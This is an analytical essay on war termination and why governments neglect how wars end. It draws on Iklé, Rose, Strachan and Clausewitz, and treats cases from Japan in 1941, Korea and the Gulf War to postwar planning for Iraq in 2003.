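# Why strategists and planners neglect how wars end

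## What does it mean to plan how a war ends?

War termination is the process by which the fighting stops and the belligerents settle the terms. Scholars also use the phrase for the study of that process, a small field shared by historians, political scientists and soldiers. A recurring complaint in the field is that governments plan their campaigns in detail but improvise the ending and what follows it. Fred Iklé made this complaint in a 1971 book, and Gideon Rose repeated it in 2010.

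Iklé was a Swiss-born American sociologist who worked on nuclear strategy with the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, and was later the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 1981 to 1988. When he died, CSIS (2011), the Washington think tank he had joined after leaving government, called him "a giant in foreign policy and national security". Rose was the editor of *Foreign Affairs*, the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, when he wrote *How Wars End*, which reviews America's wars of the past century. He had earlier handled Near Eastern and South Asian affairs on the staff of the National Security Council, according to the author's note in the book's AbeBooks listing.

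### Four things that people call the end of a war

The end of a war can mean the military decision, the ceasefire, the settlement or the postwar order. In an invented example, Karsk, a landlocked farming state, invades its neighbour Velden to seize the port through which it exports its grain. In the ninth week Karsk's army surrounds the port, and Velden's generals tell their president that no relief column can get through. This is the military decision, because one side now knows that it cannot win by fighting. The shelling continues for eleven more days, until officers from both armies sign a ceasefire. They agree where the troops will stand but leave open who owns the docks.

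Eight months later the two governments sign a treaty. Velden keeps the port, Karsk gets a thirty-year lease on the grain terminal, and the prisoners go home. This political arrangement is the settlement, and it would be one even if it were unwritten. Then somebody has to police the terminal, pay the dockers and deal with townspeople whose houses Karsk's guns destroyed. The postwar order consists of who governs, who keeps the peace and whether anyone is preparing for revenge. A staff officer in Karsk could have planned the encirclement to the hour without considering who would pay the dockers afterward.

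Success at one of these stages does not necessarily lead to the next. In *How do wars end?*, the British military historian Hew Strachan (2026) gives many examples. At Sedan in 1870, the Prussians beat the French army so completely that Napoleon III accepted the result and gave up his throne, but the French fought on without him. The Soviet Union lost three million men between June and December 1941 but also fought on. By contrast, the German government asked for terms in 1918 while its army was still in France and denied that it had lost. Strachan's explanation is that a government, its armed forces and its people each have a stake in the decision to stop and may be ready to stop at different times.

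Even the order of the stages can matter enough for the two sides to dispute it. When the United States tried to broker a peace in Ukraine in the spring of 2025, Russia wanted to go straight to a settlement and Ukraine wanted a ceasefire first. Russia held the ground, so an immediate settlement would probably have left it with Crimea and the four regions it claimed to have annexed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought long talks under a ceasefire might recover territory that three years of combat had not.

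International relations scholars draw this distinction between conflict termination, which is the end of the fighting, and conflict resolution, which removes the causes of the war and the hatreds it has added. Strachan uses the two terms to criticise "exit strategy", a phrase he thinks confuses means with ends, since no country goes to war in order to leave. His example is Oliver Letwin, a British minister whom a parliamentary committee asked in 2011 about the strategy for Afghanistan. Letwin began with helping the Afghans to stabilise their country and finished with choosing a suitable date for British withdrawal. Withdrawing on that date could end the war for Britain but would resolve nothing for the Afghans.

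The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from Rose's book defines the endgame as the stage at which the general outcome is becoming clear and the two sides are fighting or bargaining over the details. In the invented war, it runs roughly from the encirclement to the treaty. The decisive moment is the event that planners treat as success, which for Karsk's staff was the fall of the port. The aftermath is the period after that moment, when people either build a settlement or fail to. Military planners also use the term "end state" for the set of conditions that should exist when their work is over.

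### Clausewitz's two definitions

Most writing on the subject goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and wrote the unfinished treatise *On War*. He defined war as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will", and also as a part of policy, in which states carry on their political dealings "with the addition of other means". Rose reads the first definition as the coercive side of war, beating the enemy until he gives up, and the second as the constructive side, working out what one wants and how to get it.

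Every act in a war therefore has to pass two tests, one of force and one of policy. Suppose Karsk's gunners can bring on the surrender a week sooner by shelling the grain terminal. This is a good idea by the standard of force but a terrible one by the standard of policy, because the terminal is what Karsk went to war for. Judging everything twice is messy, and Rose thinks that governments avoid it by having civilians handle the politics before and after the war while generals run the part in between. On the eve of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American commander, Tommy Franks, proposed this split to the deputy secretary of defense: "You pay attention to the day after, I'll pay attention ..." The split doesn't work for a choice like the gunners', which has political consequences but has to be made during the fighting.

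In *Absolute and Real War*, a chapter of the same treatise, Clausewitz wrote that sensible people ask before they begin a war what they mean to attain by it and what they mean to attain in it. Karsk means to gain a secure outlet for its grain by the war, and to surround a port in it. In Clausewitz's terms, the outlet is the final object and the encirclement is an intermediate aim. He thought the final object should govern how much effort a state makes and what means it uses.

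Clausewitz concluded that the more a war draws in the whole mass of the states that fight it, the more necessary it becomes "not to take the first step without thinking what may be the last". The passage, which Bibliomania's *A Interdependence of the Parts in a War* reproduces in an older English translation, starts from two extreme views of war. In one, a war is a single whole, so nothing is won or lost until the final result, and a captured town has value only for what it adds to that result. In the other, a war is like a series of separate games, and a commander can keep each small win and leave the rest to later events. Clausewitz accepted both views, but he treated the first as the foundation and allowed the second only where circumstances justify it.

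A government that sets out to overthrow its neighbour needs to think about how the war will end more than one that sends a company of troops to seize a customs post. Clausewitz's demand is also fairly modest. He wanted the commander to judge from the political conditions what kind of war was probable, and to think about what the last step *may* be, but he did not ask for a timetable.

A timetable would not hold anyway, because wars change what people fight for. Strachan says that anyone who takes the policy definition as a description of how wars usually go has not read much military history. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. The promise was meant to hold the alliance together, but it enlarged what the allies were fighting for, and by March 1915 Britain had accepted that Russia could take Istanbul if they won. *War Termination*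 (Moten, 2010), the proceedings of a conference at the US military academy at West Point, opens with a 2002 warning from the American diplomat George Kennan that a country may start a war with certain purposes in mind and end up fighting for entirely different ones.

Planning how a war ends therefore has to continue after the war begins. At a minimum, the planners have to say what settlement they want, what order they expect to live with afterwards, and why the fighting they propose should lead there. They also have to find the people and money the plan requires, and revisit all of this whenever the war changes what they are fighting for.

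### Three forms of neglect

"Neglect" covers at least three different failures, and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The plainest form of neglect is to make no plan at all. Karsk's staff do not discuss who will run the terminal until the morning the dockers stay home.

A plan can also exist and go unused. A major on Karsk's staff writes forty pages about the terminal and asks for two hundred trucks and a battalion of military police, but gets neither because the general commanding the attack wants them for the attack. Similarly, before the invasion of Iraq, a group of American planners foresaw great danger in the period after the regime's collapse but dropped the matter after failing to persuade their commander, according to one of them in the Council on Foreign Relations excerpt.

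The untested plan is harder to recognise because it looks like careful preparation. Karsk sends managers, a payroll and a new customs code to the port on the assumption that dockers will work for whoever pays them, but nobody has checked this with the dockers. Beliefs about how another country's people will behave seem especially likely to go untested. The Allies hoped in 1944 that the Germans would rise against Hitler, and the United States expected Iraqis to welcome its troops with joy in 2003. Strachan traces the Allied misjudgements of Germany, and the later ones about Iraq and Afghanistan, to cultural preconceptions and uncertain intelligence.

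These three failures require different evidence. To show that there was no plan, a historian has to search the files and find nothing, which is never quite conclusive because people may have had plans they didn't write down. A plan went unused if the document exists but the orders and budgets don't follow it. To tell whether a plan was untested, the historian has to find out whether anyone with standing to object had the chance. All three failures can easily occur in the same war, in different offices.

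A bad ending does not by itself prove that planners neglected it. They may check their assumptions, get the resources they need and still fail because the enemy was also planning. A good ending may be luck. A government may also think carefully about the final stage and deliberately leave it open, which can be criticised but is hardly the same as forgetting it.

### The same complaint about scholars

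Iklé criticized the people who study war as well as those who wage it. In the revised edition of *Every War Must End*, Iklé (1991) held that historians, students of strategy and foreign policy experts had paid far more attention to how wars begin than to how they end. Others have made the same complaint. In a RAND paper, *And the Clocks Were Striking Thirteen*, Foster and Brewer (1976) found that military analysts studied the start and conduct of wars but largely ignored how to finish them on acceptable terms. Rose wrote in 2010 that endgames were "as neglected by scholars as they have been by policymakers".

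The West Point conference took place in the same year, and Moten, the army historian who edited its proceedings, called war termination "a curiously neglected topic". General Martin Dempsey, then head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, told the participants that the army had plenty of material on getting into a fight but little deep thinking on getting out of one. He said the project grew out of a talk about *America's First Battles*, a 1980s book on his shelf. The historians he brought together wrote essays on how American wars had ended, from the Revolution to the Gulf War of 1991. The foreword presents the essays as reflections, with no formula for success.

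The judgement had softened only a little by May 2026. Strachan, writing as Europe watched wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, calls the literature on war termination "comparatively under-developed" beside the literature on causes. He attributes this partly to professional habit. Diplomatic historians studied the negotiations before a war, stopped when the fighting began and resumed when it ended. International relations theorists concentrated on causes because they hoped to prevent the next war. Popular military history probably contributed to the neglect. Edward Creasy's *Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World*, a best-seller of 1851, started a genre that taught readers to look for the outcome of a war in a single battle. One imitator's book, published in 1923, ended with the Marne, a battle that saved France in 1914 and prolonged the war by four years.

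Strachan's more contentious explanation is "securitisation", the habit of treating war as one threat on a spectrum that also includes terrorism, floods and climate change. French doctrine used to describe a sequence from peace through crisis to war. In 2021 the French chief of defence staff replaced it with a continuum of competition, dispute and confrontation, in which neither peace nor war is a separate stage. Strachan argues that people who can't tell peace from war won't know how to get from one to the other. He may be right that this blurring makes the neglect of war endings worse now, but it can't be the original cause, because he dates the blurring mainly to the years after 2001 and Iklé was already complaining about the neglect in 1971.

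These writers base their complaint about scholars on an informed impression, with no count of books or articles. They all made it while introducing their own work on endings, when authors are most inclined to see a gap in the literature. Since about 2000, political scientists, among them Hein Goemans and Branislav Slantchev, have built a body of theory about endings that treats fighting as a source of information. Each side learns how strong and how determined the other is, and the war can stop once their expectations are close enough for a bargain. That theory mostly concerns when belligerents agree to stop, not what happens afterwards, such as who pays the dockers. Even if the literature were thin, that would be weak evidence about governments, since a general staff can plan an ending without academic work on the subject and can ignore such work when it exists.

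## What did Iklé and Rose argue?

Iklé published *Every War Must End* while the United States was struggling to get out of Vietnam, and Rose published *How Wars End* while it was struggling to get out of Iraq and Afghanistan. Both complained that strategists and planners neglect how wars end. Iklé mostly asked why governments keep fighting when they no longer stand to gain by it, while Rose asked why American governments so often ended wars with a different result from the one they had fought for.

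### Iklé's book and its prefaces

Iklé was head of the social science department at RAND when the first edition of *Every War Must End*, a book of only about 130 pages, came out in April 1971. Jean Klein (1972), in his review *Iklé, Fred Charles, Every War Must End*, wrote that Vietnam had inspired the book but that it does not discuss current conflicts and takes most of its examples from the two world wars. Klein added that Iklé's earlier research on the bombing of cities in the Second World War had left him with no illusions about what bombing could achieve against North Vietnam.

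Iklé added prefaces to *Every War Must End* in 1991, in response to the Gulf War, and in 2005, in response to the war in Iraq. In the first, he drew three lessons for the United States. It should not commit forces without a clear military strategy, send them merely to demonstrate resolve, or count on "punishing" an enemy by bombing targets that have no bearing on his military defeat. The arms control expert Michael Krepon (2013), in a post also called *Every War Must End*, dated these lessons to 1971. But *Differences in intervention risks between the Civil Wars in Libya and Vietnam* (2011), a hostile blog review, quotes them from the 1991 preface with page numbers. In the 2005 preface, Iklé faulted the allies for concentrating on punishing Iraqi leaders, for not seeking a formal surrender under which they could have rebuilt the Iraqi army, and for failing to keep public order.

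### Why wars go on too long

In 1971, Iklé observed that governments put great effort into moving forces to a war and into particular operations, but that very few people had the time or opportunity to consider all of this together and estimate how the war could end. Eldon Carr, an infantry officer at the US Army War College, quoted this passage in *The Role of the Military in Ending Limited Wars* (1973) and saw the same failure in Korea and Vietnam. Iklé also wrote that leaders "often implicitly assume answers to questions that they have never examined". For example, a president may have a clear political aim but never ask whether the army's plan can achieve it.

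Once the war is under way, the same leaders have to judge whether to continue, and the evidence rarely settles the matter. According to Kirkus Reviews (1971), Iklé wanted planners to weigh the men and resources each side can still mobilise, the chance that outside powers will step in, and the strain the nation is willing to endure. Nobody can combine these into a single figure. Suppose the invented war between Karsk and Velden had entered a second year. One minister in Karsk could argue for continuing by citing the number of shells Velden had left, while another could argue for stopping by citing the number of countries that might send Velden more. Both figures would be accurate, so neither minister would have to change his mind.

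Iklé's best example of a precise estimate that ended in a guess is Germany's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1917. *There is No New Thing Under the Sun*, Shoshana Bryen's 2019 review for the Jewish Policy Center, recounts that German planners knew how much Britain imported, how many ships carried it and when essential goods would run out. They then assumed that the British public would force its government to give in within five months, before American help could count for much. The British held out, and the Americans entered the war. Klein thought every believer in controlled escalation should study Iklé's pages on the campaign. He also took the book as a reason to doubt systems analysis, the quantitative method then in fashion at the Pentagon, as a guide to military affairs.

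The submarine campaign was an escalation meant to force a quick peace, and Iklé doubted that such escalations usually work. The atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did shorten a war, but an escalation that falls short of winning tends to make the enemy less willing to settle. People under heavier attack hate the attacker more and have a new reason to fear that he will attack again after any compromise. In the 1991 preface, Iklé added that a despot does not ask for peace merely because his people are suffering, and gave Kim Il Sung and Ho Chi Minh as examples.

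Losses also change what people want from the war. Iklé writes that both government and public come to feel that the outcome "ought to justify the sacrifices" they have already made, so terms that would have satisfied them in the first month later seem insulting. Success can also lead a side to demand more. In December 1950, when Chinese troops had driven the United Nations forces back down the Korean peninsula, the Soviet ambassador to the UN made the withdrawal of foreign troops the first condition of a settlement. Nine days later the Chinese foreign minister asked for their withdrawal from Taiwan as well. Carr, who takes the example from Iklé, notes that the communist governments had to drop these conditions before talks could start. According to Klein, Germany and Austria-Hungary gave up chances of a good settlement in the First World War because they hoped to win permanent security on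 the battlefield. Austria-Hungary could have made a separate peace and kept its territory, but it put its ally's interests before its own.

By this stage hardly anyone in the government can argue for peace. A minister who belittles the war aims is telling the public that the men at the front are dying for nothing. Peace may also require the leader to leave office, which he can hardly ask his ministers to debate frankly. Governments in this position divide into hawks and doves, and the hawks call the doves traitors. The accusation can outlast the war. After 1918 many Germans believed that politicians had stabbed an undefeated army in the back, so the people who had misjudged the war didn't have to admit it. Klein feared that others would use the legend again.

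Finland shows that a government can get out of a losing war. In 1944 its military chief, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, told the Germans that Germany would survive defeat but that a nation of barely four million might not, and he made a separate peace with the Soviet Union. Carr concluded that a country may have to wait for a leader whose patriotism nobody can question, such as Mannerheim, de Gaulle or Eisenhower. Waiting for such a leader is a poor plan, and Iklé himself concluded that governments should prevent wars from starting. He did not trust nuclear deterrence to do this, because it depends on leaders acting rationally, and the previous five chapters of his book had described the ways in which they don't.

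### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Iklé's main example of a plan without an ending is Japan's attack on the United States. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and depended on oil that the Americans, British and Dutch controlled. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which amounted to an economic blockade. Louis Morton describes the alarm in Tokyo in *Japan's Decision for War*, a study for the US Army's official history. The head of the government's Planning Board thought the country would collapse within two years under the blockade. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised giving up the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with Washington.

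Meanwhile, Japan's preparations for starting the war were well advanced. By January 1941, pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya, two ministries were printing money for the territories Japan meant to take, and Admiral Yamamoto's staff were working on a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor. In August, the army and navy compared four sequences of conquest. The navy wanted to take the Philippines first and then Malaya, and the army wanted the reverse. They agreed to attack both at once because no other plan satisfied both services. On 6 September, a conference before the Emperor decided to prepare for war by the end of October while continuing negotiations, according to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a timeline from Japan's archives.

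The service chiefs wrote that it would be "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States". They expected to establish an invincible position and hoped that they could then influence events and end the war. The political scientist Dominic Tierney (2014), in *Mastering the Endgame of War*, quotes their further hope that American public opinion might change. Nagano told the Emperor that even a decisive naval victory would not end the war, because Japan had no means of breaking the enemy's will to fight. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, said that one sometimes had to jump, eyes closed, off the veranda of the Kiyomizu Temple, which juts out over a cliff in Kyoto. The government made its final decision on 1 December.

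The Japanese leaders looked for a way to end the war, reported that they could not see one, and went to war anyway. They had something closer to an untested plan than to no plan. Their whole strategy relied on the belief that Americans would tire of the fighting, which was hard to reconcile with a surprise attack on an American harbour.

The Japanese case is a little less clear-cut than Iklé's readers tend to make it. Bryen says the Japanese discussed when to strike and not whether to, but Morton shows that the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, tried from the end of July until he resigned in October to win his colleagues over to a less aggressive policy. Nagano had also recommended a deal. The leaders had a reason for haste, too. If a government believes it will be helpless in two years, a war with a small chance of ending well may seem better than waiting. This defence is weaker because the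 army had already ruled out the other way to escape the blockade, which was to withdraw from China as the Americans wanted. Morton says the military leaders would never accept that, so they compared a war whose end they could not foresee only with certain decline, and left out the concession that might have avoided both.

### Rose on the split between soldiers and civilians

Rose finds two aspects of war in Clausewitz, the coercive and the constructive, and argues that the first is habitually left to generals and the second to civilians. He grants that this division seems logical. It can even appear to work in the early and middle stages, when the combatants are busy trying to defeat each other and the political questions can wait. Those questions all return in the endgame, and by then the civilians are badly placed to answer them.

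One reason is that governments lose their leverage once the fighting stops. Rose told HistoryNet that if a government absolutely has to achieve something, it had better do so before the shooting stops, because afterwards "things freeze up". An advancing army can force the enemy to accept conditions that it can only request once it is preparing to go home. The other reason, Rose argues in his book, is that by the endgame leaders and publics care so much about beating the enemy that they find it hard to switch to thinking about a stable settlement.

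In 1918, for example, Woodrow Wilson wanted a generous peace with Germany and feared that the generals would be too harsh. But he believed that only military commanders were competent to set the terms of an armistice, so he left the terms to them. They demanded the German fleet and large amounts of equipment, and Marshal Foch thought the result was unconditional surrender in all but name, according to a review of Rose's book from the Hoover Institution. In 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf likewise negotiated the Gulf War ceasefire on his own, at the Iraqi border town of Safwan. He agreed that the Iraqis could fly their helicopter gunships, and Saddam Hussein used them to put down a rebellion. Schwarzkopf's air commander, Charles Horner, said later that the military had been busy planning the war and "thought that somebody else was planning the peace".

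### Power and the lessons of the last war

The split explains why endgames go badly, but not why a government chooses one course in an endgame over another. To account for those choices, Rose considers the three explanations that scholars of international relations usually offer. Realists look at power and material interest, their critics look at domestic politics, ideology and bureaucratic manoeuvring, and a third group looks at what leaders have in their minds. Rose concludes that each helps with some cases, but that a country's power and the lessons its leaders drew from their last war are enough to outline a surprisingly large part of the explanation. Scholars call this approach neoclassical realism, which starts with power and then adds other factors.

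A weak state has to take the terms it can get, but a very powerful one can hold out for extra conditions and bear the consequences. The lessons of the last war affect which conditions it demands, and these tend to be ones that would have prevented whatever went wrong then. This explains the subtitle of Rose's book, *Why We Always Fight the Last Battle*.

His most striking case is the end of the Korean War. Armistice talks began in July 1951, and by the end of that year the two sides had dealt with the armistice line and the postwar security arrangements. The remaining issue was what to do with the prisoners. The usual practice was for each side to hand back everyone it held, and General Matthew Ridgway, the UN commander, mainly wanted the American prisoners home. But President Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, felt guilty that the United States had forced Soviet prisoners to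 go back to Stalin in 1945, and they resented having to accept a stalemate. They decided that no prisoner in UN hands would have to return against his will.

The number of prisoners who refused to go home surprised them. By the Hoover Institution's account, only 70,000 of 132,000 North Koreans and 5,000 of 25,000 Chinese wanted to return. Anti-communist trustees in the camps had used force to make some prisoners refuse, and nobody told Truman. The Chinese broke off the talks in May 1952. Eisenhower took office the following January with no better options than Truman had had, and in May 1953 he approved a plan for massive escalation that might have included atomic weapons against China. The Chinese gave way before he could carry it out, and the settlement of July 1953 was nearly the same as the position of two years earlier.

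Rose counts more than 124,000 UN casualties, including 9,000 American deaths, in the period when repatriation was the only issue still in dispute. He thinks this can be explained only by the memory of 1945, which made Truman want the policy, together with America's enormous mid-century strength, which let him sustain it. Two presidents from different parties held to the policy, so party politics probably doesn't explain much.

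The casualty figure covers all the casualties from those months, and it does not show that peace would have followed at once if Truman had backed down. The Chinese and North Koreans were also choosing to fight on over the prisoners. If the camp figures are accurate, Truman's policy spared about 82,000 people a forced return. One can accept that the policy achieved this and still think the casualties were too high.

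The explanation is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. American power allowed Truman to hold out, but it would equally have allowed him to settle, so the explanation depends mostly on the memory of 1945. He could have drawn other lessons from the Second World War, and it isn't clear that someone in 1950 who knew all about his past and America's strength could have predicted which memory would matter. Iklé's account fits the facts about as well, because the United States had failed to unify Korea and then found a new aim that might make the stalemate look like a moral success.

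### The other American wars

Rose describes other American wars in the same way. In the First World War, Wilson hoped for a peace without victory, but by helping the Allies win he left them free to impose the settlement he had wanted to prevent. In Europe in the Second World War, Roosevelt needed Stalin to destroy Hitler and had no backup plan in case Stalin wanted a different postwar order, not even for supplying West Berlin if the Soviets cut it off. Against Japan in 1945, American officials did debate which terms would serve their interests, but they relied more on past lessons and national ideology than on calculations of power. In Vietnam, Nixon tried to negotiate while threatening to escalate. When that failed, he accepted an agreement that got American troops and prisoners out and opened the way for South Vietnam's fall two years later. In Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush's administration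 had extraordinary freedom of action and convinced itself that it could hand the country over quickly.

Nixon's case shows how lessons from an earlier war can mislead. Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, believed that credible threats of massive escalation had ended the Korean War. But Rose gives at least as much credit to Stalin's death, after which Moscow was less willing to support the Chinese and North Koreans. If Rose is right, Nixon took to Vietnam a method that may never have worked on its own. South Vietnam was also harder to defend than South Korea, because its border was long and porous rather than well defined.

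### Colin Powell and the hundred hours

Iklé's and Rose's standards lead to different judgments of the 1991 Gulf War, and the difference centres on Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser. A reader's blog post, *All Wars Must End* (2007), says without citing a source that Powell consciously followed Iklé's book in managing the war.

Powell began by asking the right sort of question. In *My American Journey*, he recalls asking at a White House meeting in August 1990 whether it was worth going to war to liberate Kuwait. He calls this "a Clausewitzian question" and says that he wanted to know what the military should prepare for. He felt a chill in the room and concluded that he had overstepped, because his job was to give military advice. The episode illustrates the split that Rose complains about well.

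The war that followed had a limited aim and ample force. Iklé approved, and wrote in his 1991 preface that American strategy had sought "to heed every one of these lessons". Rose described how the war ended in a talk at the Carnegie Council in January 2011. With the Iraqi army beaten, Powell told President George H. W. Bush that he expected to report the next day that the forces had achieved all their objectives. Bush asked why they should not stop that night. The chief of staff, John Sununu, pointed out that a ceasefire at midnight would make the ground war exactly one hundred hours long, and people liked that. Powell telephoned Schwarzkopf, who said he would check with his commanders and then agreed, though Rose found no record that he did check. Several of the officials' deputies, who had been waiting outside, told Rose that they had thought the decision premature.

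Bush had announced at the start that he aimed to get Iraq out of Kuwait and to make the Gulf secure and stable. Nobody had worked out what the second aim would require. Rose points out that Saddam had been outside Kuwait before he invaded it, so driving him out could hardly be enough to make the Gulf secure. The administration assumed that some Iraqi officer would overthrow Saddam after such a humiliation. Instead the Shiites and Kurds rose up, Saddam crushed them, and the United States had to contain Iraq for more than a decade, which it had never planned to do.

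The 1991 Gulf War ended successfully by the standard of Iklé's 1971 book, because the government stopped when it had achieved its military aim and did not go on to pursue a larger one. Rose counts the ending as a failure because the victory settled so little. Both verdicts seem fair, since a government can stop in good time without having decided what it wants to leave behind. Still, it isn't obvious that better planning would have produced a good outcome in Iraq. Rose joked that the Bush family had got into trouble by staying out of Baghdad and then by going there. He argues only that some officials predicted the trouble in 1991, and that even a rudimentary backup plan would have helped. By 2005 Iklé had moved some way towards this view, since his complaints about Iraq were largely about what the allies failed to do after they had won.

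### What the reviewers disputed

A Kirkus reviewer in 1971 thought Iklé's advice was obvious, since it amounted to saying that people find it hard to be rational in the heat of battle and that it is better not to have a war at all. Rose more or less invites the same objection by calling his own advice common sense. But if the advice is so simple, someone has to explain why capable people keep failing to take it. When HistoryNet asked him about this, Rose said that leaders "haven't bothered" to think as carefully as they should, which restates the problem. He also explains their choices by power and memory, yet warns that future leaders who stumble will have only themselves to blame. He can hold both views because he thinks circumstances influence leaders without forcing them, but he doesn't say how strong that influence is.

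Tierney explains the American record differently. He thinks it comes from overconfidence combined with a dislike of using soldiers for nation-building. On this view, a government could neglect how a war would end even if it had no recent war to learn the wrong lesson from.

Klein criticised Iklé for paying too little attention to modern forms of conflict and for offering no model or typology of how wars end, but he considered these minor faults in a book meant only to open up the subject. He also expected readers to object to Iklé's partial defence of appeasement, and Bryen did. Iklé had argued that before the late 1930s the word meant calming a dispute through concessions before it became a war, and that this sometimes works. Bryen replied that a country that gains from making threats may make more of them. The objection matters for Iklé's whole argument because, if the best way to end a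 war is to prevent it, governments need to know whether a concession will prevent a war or encourage one.

The blog review *Differences in intervention risks between the Civil Wars in Libya and Vietnam* disputes much of Iklé's history, including his accounts of Suez and Vietnam. Its best point is against his claim in the 1991 preface that democracies lose public support for a war if they cause unnecessary destruction. It points out that in the Second World War the British public wanted to hit German cities harder than the Germans had hit theirs. This counts against the preface but fits the 1971 book quite well, where Iklé argued that fighting makes people more hostile and less willing to compromise.

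Rose formed his argument before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, in a dissertation that he then put aside for many years. Iraq is therefore a better test of the argument than the wars he drew it from. It is not a clean test, because he finished the book knowing what had happened there.

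## What happened to the planning for postwar Iraq in 2003?

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad in about three weeks. The Iraqi police and army went home, looters stripped the capital, and American troops, who had no orders to keep the peace, stood aside. An insurgency grew from May onwards. In *After Saddam*, a study for the US Army that RAND finished in 2004 and published in 2008, Nora Bensahel and six colleagues asked why the Americans were so unprepared. They found that many officials had foreseen trouble and suggested ways to deal with it, but few if any of these ideas got into the war plan. The study relies heavily on interviews, most of them anonymous, with participants who had some interest in recalling their own foresight.

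American planners divided the war into four phases. Phase III was major combat, and Phase IV was stabilising the country afterwards. Many documents covered Phase IV, and it is puzzling that they had so little effect on what the army did.

### Desert Crossing and the size of the force

After American aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998, General Anthony Zinni noticed that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. Zinni headed Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East. He asked other agencies to help him think through what would follow Saddam's fall, in an exercise called Desert Crossing. The main seminar ran from 28 to 30 June 1999 and drew more than 70 people, including officials from the State Department and the CIA, according to a summary at the Hoover Institution.

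They expected rival groups to compete for power and thought Iraq might split along religious or ethnic lines, according to the declassified papers described in Strother's *Post-Saddam Iraq* (2006). They also thought that even secure borders and restored order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or as a tool of foreigners. Zinni then asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and others to each write part of a reconstruction plan, but they were not interested. He retired in 2000. When war looked likely, he telephoned his old headquarters and told them to revisit Desert Crossing. He said they replied that they had never heard of it.

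Victor Renuart, an air force general, remembered it differently. He said that the planners had considered the exercise and rejected it because it called for three armoured divisions and they wanted one, with some light infantry. Both men may be right, since whoever took Zinni's call may not have known what more senior officers had read. Whether the headquarters lost its own study or rejected it, the study went unused. Nobody wrote the reconstruction plan that Zinni wanted to go with it, which is a clearer case of neglect.

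Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, enough to flood the towns and villages at once, because he expected security to be the first problem. His successor, Tommy Franks, began with a version that needed 385,000, but the secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, insisted on far fewer. By Strother's figures, Rumsfeld approved about 160,000.

The invasion force was large enough to beat the Iraqi army but probably too small to police the country. RAND points out that Bosnia and Kosovo had roughly 20 peacekeepers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, Iraq's 25 million people would have required half a million. In Baghdad, a city of about six million, the army could spare no more than 15,000 soldiers for active security work, or 2.4 per 1,000. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the number a country needs also depends on its terrain and on how many people resist, but Baghdad's was about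 an eighth of the Balkan figure.

### Tommy Franks and the day after

Franks thought about the aftermath, at least in outline. He told President George W. Bush in December 2001 that Phase IV would be the longest phase and would take years. In August 2002 he told Bush and the National Security Council that he expected to have up to 250,000 troops in Iraq when major combat ended. He also said that when the Americans left should depend on whether Iraqis could govern themselves, not on a fixed timetable, and nobody on the council objected. He worried about "catastrophic success", in which the regime would collapse before anyone was ready to take over.

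Most of this comes from the memoir Franks published in 2004, when he had good reason to show that he had foreseen the trouble. But the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has posted slides from 2002 that partly support his account. They list Phase IV actions, including establishing a secure environment and helping with recovery.

Franks's remark about leaving "the day after" to the civilians also comes from his memoir. RAND observes that he often mentions Phase IV in the book but never specifies what American forces were supposed to do in it. He and his senior officers assumed that civilians would take charge, although no civilian organisation capable of running Iraq existed. Nobody settled who would be responsible for policing, humanitarian relief or civilian government, though officials from USAID, the American aid agency, recalled Central Command repeatedly telling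 them that it would not be the military.

In February 2003, researchers at the Army War College published a list of 135 tasks that would need doing in postwar Iraq. They judged that in the first six months the military would have to do 70 of these alone and share another 28 with civilians, because soldiers would be there and most civilians would not. This amounted to a detailed refutation of the division of labour that Franks put into practice a month later. RAND calls the list the most comprehensive that anyone produced, inside or outside the government.

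The gap had already come up in December 2002, when Central Command rehearsed the invasion in a war game called Internal Look. Gary Luck, a retired general serving as an adviser, asked what the military's role would be in Phase IV, and nobody had a ready answer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered a new planning group, Task Force IV. When its members arrived in Tampa in January 2003, technicians were still wiring their offices. They received no formal guidance, so they took their objectives largely from public statements, especially a Pentagon official's Senate testimony in February.

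The task force calculated that the postwar headquarters would need at least 90 battalions or their equivalent, but its plan went unused. It was an outside body led by a one-star general, whom the important people at Central Command outranked, and it had disbanded by the end of March. Some of its members took their hard drives with them, and no office took responsibility for the gigabytes of documents they had written.

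### The Phase IV planners' warning

The most pointed warning came from planners at the headquarters that ran the ground war, under Lieutenant General David McKiernan. They tested their campaign in war games in early 2003, and Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson, their chief of intelligence planning, directed a "red team" to look for weaknesses. By mid-February some of them had concluded that the campaign, if it worked, would undermine its own purpose. It aimed to break every means by which the regime controlled the country, which would leave a period when nobody was in control and terrorists, criminals and former officials could take advantage. If the advance was fast, American troops would also be in the wrong places to prevent this. The group recommended planning to control the borders, deciding which sites to protect first, and setting aside enough resources to restore order throughout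 Iraq.

McKiernan heard the warning in February but kept his combat plan, and nobody on the staff raised the matter with him again. Peterson, in an account that Rose quotes at length, explained that the planners and their commander had all learned to see war as fighting. He wrote that "only a fool" would have proposed taking resources from a battle that had not yet begun in order to deal with conditions that might never occur. James Conway, whose marines helped take Baghdad, gave a similar reason when asked why postwar planning comes second: "you shoot the wolf closer to the sled."

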